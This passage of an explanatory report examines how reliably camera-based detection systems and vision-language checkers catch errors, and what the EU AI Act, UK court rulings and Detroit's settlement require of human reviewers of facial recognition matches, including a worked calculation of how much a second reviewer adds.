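The guarantee assumes that calibration images and new images are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mixture of situations and their order carries no information. Fog, a new camera or a change of season can break this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee also fails when the mix of cases changes, even if each kind of case looks the same as before.

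In Sandireddy's results, the 5% was an average over all images with fire or smoke. The detectors missed under 1% of the images that showed both, but 8% to 9% of those that showed only smoke. A camera meant to catch fires early will mostly see smoke without flames, so its real miss rate could be well above the target.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the damage from a change in conditions, using new, unlabelled images. The method compares the scores the model gives to all possible labels before and after the change, then gives more weight to the calibration examples that best match the new conditions. The limit can be loose, but an operator could use it as a warning that the old threshold needs checking.

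Conformal prediction can also put a safety margin around a box. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) enlarged boxes in driving images so that they would contain the true box at least about 80% of the time. On one data set, the enlarged boxes did so 88% of the time. A car can use the margin to keep its distance from a cyclist whose position is uncertain. The method can't help with a cyclist the detector missed, because there is no box to enlarge.

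### Comparing frames and sensors

Waiting for a detection to last several frames, as Dumitru and Spînu's system does, removes brief false alarms but not lasting ones, and it adds a delay of two or three seconds.

A stricter check is whether the object also moves as it should. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a drone system that applies this check to objects detected as people. On 4,200 frames that contained nobody, it cut false detections from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame. Raising the detection threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 instead cut them to 0.012. Because the frames contained no people, these results don't show how many real people either method would reject. A movement check could plausibly reject an injured person who is lying still.

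Two sensors can check each other without waiting for more frames, though the system has to wait for the slower sensor. In the driving scenes that Cao and colleagues studied, lidar found 42% of the objects that the camera missed, and the camera found 22% of those that lidar missed. The camera was especially useful for small objects, since it alone found 17% of traffic cones but only 3% of trucks.

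When the sensors disagree, the car's software still has to determine which one is right. The study counted only real objects, but on the road, something that only the lidar detects may be a cloud of spray. Comparing the sensors also doesn't reveal the 31% of objects that neither detects.

### Monitors that try to predict a miss

A monitor for unfamiliar images compares the values an image produces inside the detector's network with those that ordinary training images produced, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested three such monitors in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, using a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of photographs. In the photographs that the monitors accepted, it found only slightly more, 65.1% to 65.5%. Detectors often miss people in ordinary photographs, and an unfamiliar photograph may cause no error.

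The researchers' own monitor learned from examples of people the detector had missed. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and treats a large difference as a sign of a possible error. When the monitor was set to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the share of people found in accepted images rose to 84.5%. In images of rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they expect the second network to add a lot of computing and suggest running the check only once every few frames.

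A monitor that needs much less computation summarises the detector's internal values with simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, and tracks them over four frames. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested it in *TRIM* on a lidar detector that missed at least one road user ahead of the car in 15% of frames. The monitor takes only about a millisecond, but when set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of the frames without one. Of 6,019 frames, it would flag about 4,700, and only 18% of those flags would be right, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random.

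When set to catch half of the faulty frames, the monitor also flags 24% of the good ones, and 27% of its flags are correct. The detector's own confidence scores did worse than chance at identifying faulty frames, probably because busy scenes contain more objects that the detector can miss and also more that it finds with high confidence. The monitor flags whole frames, so even when a flag is correct, a reviewer would have to search the scene for the missing object.

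### A second model that re-examines alerts

Vision-language models can take over some of the checking that reviewers do now. *Is It Still There?* (2026) describes a system that looks for objects moved, added or removed in a place, a task similar to spotting an abandoned bag. A geometric program proposes changes, and a vision-language model then examines the spot where each one should be. Adding the vision-language model raised precision from 34% to 62% and the share of real changes found from 58% to 60%. It removed many false alerts caused by lighting and clutter, but the system still missed two in five real changes.

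A checking model can also dismiss correct alerts. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six large models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 112 frames with wildfire smoke and 112 without. The models detected smoke in 51% to 64% of the frames that contained it. Given a reference frame from the same camera, they detected 55% to 74%, though four of the models raised somewhat more false alarms. If one of these models could cancel a detector's alerts, it might discard those for a quarter or more of the real fires. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because smoke that a detector has already found tends to be easier to see.

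The second model in the shoplifting system described earlier takes 0.5 to 3 seconds on dedicated hardware, according to *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*. That is fast enough for a shop, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 42 metres in that time. The model can also report a theft that did not happen, and it never examines shoppers the first filter did not flag. An operator could limit the damage from wrong dismissals by having the second model move alerts down the queue instead of deleting them, and by having people check a sample of those at the bottom.

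### What a system should do when in doubt

A check is useful only if the system can respond sensibly to a warning. A car can slow down, stop, or ask a remote assistant for help. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts braking distance from about 14 metres to 5, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

How a car responds to warnings has to suit how often they are false. The monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues checked two frames a second. Even when set to catch only half of the faulty frames, it would raise a false warning every two or three seconds on average. Braking hard each time would risk a rear-end collision, but the car could leave a slightly larger gap to the vehicle ahead with little disadvantage.

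Stopping is dangerous on a motorway, on a level crossing or in a tunnel. Waymo's stalled cars blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco power cut. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car must find a free space using the same sensors it has just flagged as unreliable. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while pulling over. Designers therefore have to decide in advance where a car may stop and give it enough backup equipment to get there.

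A camera system that only raises alerts has to either send or withhold a doubtful one. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that queries a vision-language model about each sampled frame of surveillance video and raises no alert if the answer is unclear. Withholding the alert is reasonable for a doubtful face match, because a false alert can get an innocent person stopped. But when the system is watching for people on railway tracks, a missed alert is more dangerous than a false one.

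Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) describes an updated wildlife classifier that can warn of animals raiding crops at the edge of a park. Recognising domestic animals as well as wild ones removed all 11 false alarms in the test, but missed alarms rose from three to five. Where a miss would be serious, a system could send a separate "cannot tell" message. If a camera fogged up, for example, the reviewer would know not to assume that the platform was empty.

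### What a log has to contain

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car had stored every label and predicted path. Some camera systems keep comparable records. The shoplifting system logs each verdict of the second model with its score and a snapshot, and Dumitru and Spînu's keeps a log of all detections as well as one of alarms. Cavasin and colleagues' system stores flagged frames, times and the model's answers, which is enough to study a false alert but not a miss. To investigate both, an operator would need to keep:

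- the software version, threshold, zones and alert rules in use at the time, with a record of who changed them
- the times at which the camera captured the image, the system raised the alert and a reviewer opened it, along with any skipped frames or camera faults
- detections below the threshold, and alerts that a filter or second model dismissed
- what the reviewer saw and decided, and what people on the scene found
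- a random sample of unflagged video, and the results of staged tests

The people who use these records need different things. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A real-time reviewer needs the image immediately, a developer checking whether a camera has become less reliable since autumn needs months of scores, and a compliance officer needs to know who raised the threshold.

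Keeping unflagged video means storing pictures of people who have done nothing suspicious. The sample can be small, since 3,000 ten-second clips amount to about a third of what one camera records in a day. Police can't take such a sample from live facial recognition while they delete the faces that don't match, so a force would have to rely on tests in which its own officers walk past the cameras.

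The operator also has to keep the records long enough for somebody to ask for them. RATP's 24-hour limit is long enough to check yesterday's alerts, but if a passenger waited a week to report an assault that the system missed, the records would be gone.

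## What does the law ask of the human reviewer, and can it be done?

Legislators and courts often treat human review as a safeguard against errors in camera software. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the reviewer's task in the most detail. British judges have twice ruled on police use of live facial recognition, and the government plans a new law. Neither the Act nor the judgments specify how many of the software's errors the reviewer must catch.

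### Which camera systems the AI Act covers

The Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the Annex III entries on biometrics, which cover remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition.

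Remote biometric identification means finding out who somebody is by comparing their face, voice or another bodily feature with a database, usually from a distance. It includes live facial recognition and searches of stored images. It can also include software that searches a media archive for public figures, an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics*.

| Camera system | Treatment under the Act |
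|---|---|
| Real-time facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with three exceptions; high-risk where allowed |
| Face search of stored images | High-risk |
| Passport gate that compares travellers with their own passports | Outside the entry on remote identification |
| Cameras that score workers' performance or behaviour | High-risk |
| Software that infers workers' emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
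| Detection of guns, intruders or abandoned luggage | No obvious entry in Annex III |
| Vision software in cars | Mostly left to vehicle safety law |

A European school could probably use a gun detection system like the one at Kenwood High School without having to follow the Act's oversight rules, even though a false alert can bring armed police.

The ban on real-time police identification has three exceptions, which Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, quotes in full. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use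 in advance. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output.

The ban on inferring emotions applies in workplaces and schools. The Act doesn't count tiredness or pain as an emotion, so an employer may use a camera that measures how long a driver's eyes stay closed. The employer may not use the same pictures to score how cheerful the driver looks.

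### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight rules. Companies have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
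- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under an extra rule for remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An explanatory passage in the Act, which Mishcon de Reya also quotes, says the rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary delay.

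The two-person rule has a wide exception. It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match is most likely to end in a stop or an arrest. A country could let its police rely on one person to confirm a match, while a shop searching for banned customers would always need two, assuming it could legally use the technology at all.

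The requirement about automation bias is also modest. Reviewers need only be able to stay aware of the bias, and a company might try to meet that standard with a warning in the manual. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. The power to reverse an output doesn't help when the system fails to flag something, and Article 14 doesn't mention staged events or samples of unflagged video.

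### What applies now and what was postponed

The oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the official journal on 24 July. According to the National Law Review, the regulation took effect three days later and postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including those used in employment and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027.

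The bans kept their original date, as the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on most real-time police identification in public | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 for Annex III systems, including the two-person rule | 2 December 2027 |
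| Article 14 for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028 |

A European police force using live facial recognition today therefore needs a permitted purpose and an authorisation, but the Act won't require a second reviewer for another year. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* advises organisations to use that time to assess their systems and prepare the testing and monitoring that the Act will require.

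### The "human failsafe" in South Wales

When Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the force already required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to decide to act on a match before it stopped anyone. The lower court found this "human failsafe" reassuring and ruled for the police.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) reversed that result. One ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider in advance whether a policy might discriminate. The judges held that the failsafe did not satisfy this duty, because a later check of individual matches can't replace the steps an authority must take before it adopts a policy. They added that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, and pointed to the warnings juries receive about identification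 evidence. Above all, the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased.

The force relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and had seen no bias. False alerts made up 82% of the alerts for women and 66% of those for men, partly because two faces on the watchlist were so generic that they matched many passers-by. The court said the officer couldn't know whether the software was biased, because the system had deleted the data of everyone who passed without an alert. It did not rule that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges thought understandable, but they said this did not excuse the police.

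The court also found that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It did not object to live facial recognition as such, and it rejected the argument that the interference with Bridges's own privacy was disproportionate.

### The 2026 ruling on the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the later case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The two judges had to decide only whether the Met's September 2024 policy gave officers so much discretion that they could act arbitrarily. They held that it did not, because the policy limits the purposes, watchlists and locations and requires a senior officer's approval.

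The claimants did not argue that the technology was inaccurate or that its use was disproportionate, so the court did not rule on either point. It also did not rule on Thompson's claim about his own stop, which had ended in a settlement with a payment to him. The Met's commissioner later presented the judgment as recognition that accuracy and fairness had been "part of the design from the beginning". The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) supports a narrower reading, since it stresses that the judges were not assessing the technology's merits. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also points out that the narrow challenge left significant questions open.

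According to the judgment, trained officers compare the images and decide whether the match is "viable", taking account of factors such as the surroundings. They must not stop someone automatically, and an alert alone doesn't justify an arrest, search or detention. But the policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, which encourages reviewers to confirm a match when they are unsure. That may be sensible when nearly every alert is correct, but it weakens the check on the few that are wrong.

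The figures before the court fit that concern. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, the system raised 12 false alerts. Officers had no contact with the person in four of those cases and presumably approached the person in the other eight. The system mistook Thompson for his brother, and officers questioned him even though they doubted the match.

### The privacy audits and the government's plans

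The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published findings on five police forces in August 2026. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied better with the rules when they used live facial recognition than when they searched stored images. The regulator still wanted better senior oversight, staff training, records and checks for accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*).

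Training and records are easier to inspect than a reviewer's judgement. A police force can keep a complete register of its training courses and still not know what share of false alerts its officers reject.

On 4 November 2026, the government announced its plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use only systems that had passed independent tests for bias, and could deploy them only where they believed wanted people might be. A legal code of practice would set common rules for all forces, and shops and other businesses would get a separate code.

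The announcement mentions a human decision only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who is confident in the technology "with a real police officer making the final decision". In the accompanying response to the public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and obligations for the people who use these systems. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks what "meaningful oversight" will mean in practice and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when the commissioner made the statement in mid-November.

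### Detroit asks for other evidence

Detroit's rule differs from the European one. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

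The European rule requires another person to look at the same face, while Detroit's requires detectives to look for evidence unrelated to the face, such as the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps. Officers on the street don't have time for that, but they can ask for documents.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of the false alerts and police act only if both confirm a match. If their errors are independent, both will pass 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the false alerts. If they always agree, they will pass 20%, as one reviewer would. Most pairs will fall somewhere in between:

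share both pass = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share that each reviewer passes, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always agree. If *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.5, both reviewers pass the same 12%.

A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision is not independent, because it is easier to agree than to tell a colleague, perhaps a senior one, that they are wrong. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that each person should decide alone, but the article doesn't require anyone to hide the first answer. Even reviewers who can't see each other's answers look at the same two pictures, so both may well be fooled if the passer-by is the brother of the person on the watchlist.

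The second reviewer also rejects some correct alerts. Suppose each confirms 90% of them. The table applies these invented rates to the 290 alerts in South Wales and to 1,000 alerts at London's recent error rate:

| | South Wales: 208 of 290 wrong | London: 5 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts passed by one reviewer | 42 | 1 |
| Wrong alerts passed by two independent reviewers | 8 | 0.2 |
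| Correct alerts rejected by one reviewer | 8 | 100 |
| Correct alerts rejected by two independent reviewers | 16 | 189 |

In South Wales, the second reviewer would have stopped 33 more wrong alerts but also rejected about 7 correct ones. In London, they would stop less than one wrong alert and reject about 90 correct ones per thousand alerts. The exception for disproportionate cases is therefore easier to defend for an accurate system than for a poor one. A second reviewer who rarely disagrees with the first would reject fewer correct alerts but also catch fewer errors.

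Time is the other difficulty. If two officers take five seconds each, one after the other, the person has walked about 14 metres before anyone acts on the alert. The software could instead send the alert to both officers at once and reveal their answers only when both have replied, so the check would take only as long as the slower officer. Since extra viewing time helped only slightly in Hua and colleagues' experiment, a longer delay wouldn't necessarily make the check much better. A detective with a stored image isn't under this time pressure, so the case for two separate reviews is much stronger there.

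### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

The researcher Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't. If so, the requirement doesn't prevent the errors it is meant to. It also makes an algorithm easier to approve, because legislators and the public believe somebody will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who had the final say.

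The lower court in the Bridges case was falsely reassured in this way. It accepted the failsafe as part of the answer to a complaint about bias, although nobody had shown that the two people could detect bias. Basu's confidence in a human final decision could falsely reassure the public too.

But the argument depends on the algorithm being flawed. If 995 alerts in 1,000 are correct, the system is acceptable without relying on the weak human check, and removing the check would only mean more wrongful stops. A reviewer who catches half of the errors is still useful, as long as nobody claims they catch them all.

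Other researchers think the answer is better oversight. Gaube and colleagues agree that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do it. Under their definition, oversight has to make harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence isn't enough. Somebody has to assign the task deliberately, choose and train suitable people, and give them enough time, information and authority to intervene.

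It is hard to test whether oversight meets that standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when reviewers recognise automation bias. For face matches, however, a regulator could require forces to test reviewers with prepared false alerts, as a control room can. If a reviewer accepted 10 of 50 false alerts as matches, their true error rate on such alerts would probably be between 10% and 34%. The same test would show whether two reviewers' errors are independent. If each accepted 20% of 200 false alerts, and 24 of those were the same, the correlation between their errors would be 0.5. The prepared alerts would have to go no further than the reviewer's screen, so that nobody stopped a passer-by because of a test.

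Green accepts evidence of this kind. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, show that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after public review. The dispute is then mainly about timing and the burden of proof. A police force with no test results couldn't use the system if oversight had to be tested first, but requiring only that oversight improve over time would expose people in the street to errors while the force learns.

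### Moving control to an earlier stage

Authorities can also prevent errors before a reviewer sees them, by limiting where and why a system runs and by setting a higher threshold for alerts. The Met's own record suggests that this can greatly reduce false alerts. Holgate and Farbey report that 2.1% of its alerts from January to 10 September 2024 were false. The force raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 in stages that summer and adopted its new policy on 11 September. None of the next 453 alerts, up to the end of the year, was false. At the old rate, nine or ten of them would have been false, and the probability of none would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The higher threshold is the obvious explanation, though the new policy or different locations may have helped.

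Limits on use can look stricter than they are. Under the Met's policy, an area can qualify as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. If the two measures were unrelated, about 44% of areas would qualify (1 − 0.75²). Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The High Court refused to admit the claimants' expert evidence on how much of London this would cover, because the evidence did not help to decide whether the policy allowed arbitrary choices. A senior officer must still find each deployment proportionate, and the commander on the ground can stop it at any time.

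The European limits are much tighter. The Met's hotspot watchlists can include people suspected of theft, but the AI Act doesn't allow real-time identification for that crime. With a stricter list of crimes, police scan fewer innocent people and probably get fewer false alerts, but they also make fewer arrests.

But approval and audits can't settle an individual case. An officer who authorises a deployment in the morning doesn't know that the system will flag a wanted man's brother in the afternoon. Someone still has to compare the faces, ask the brother who he is and let him go if his answer is convincing.
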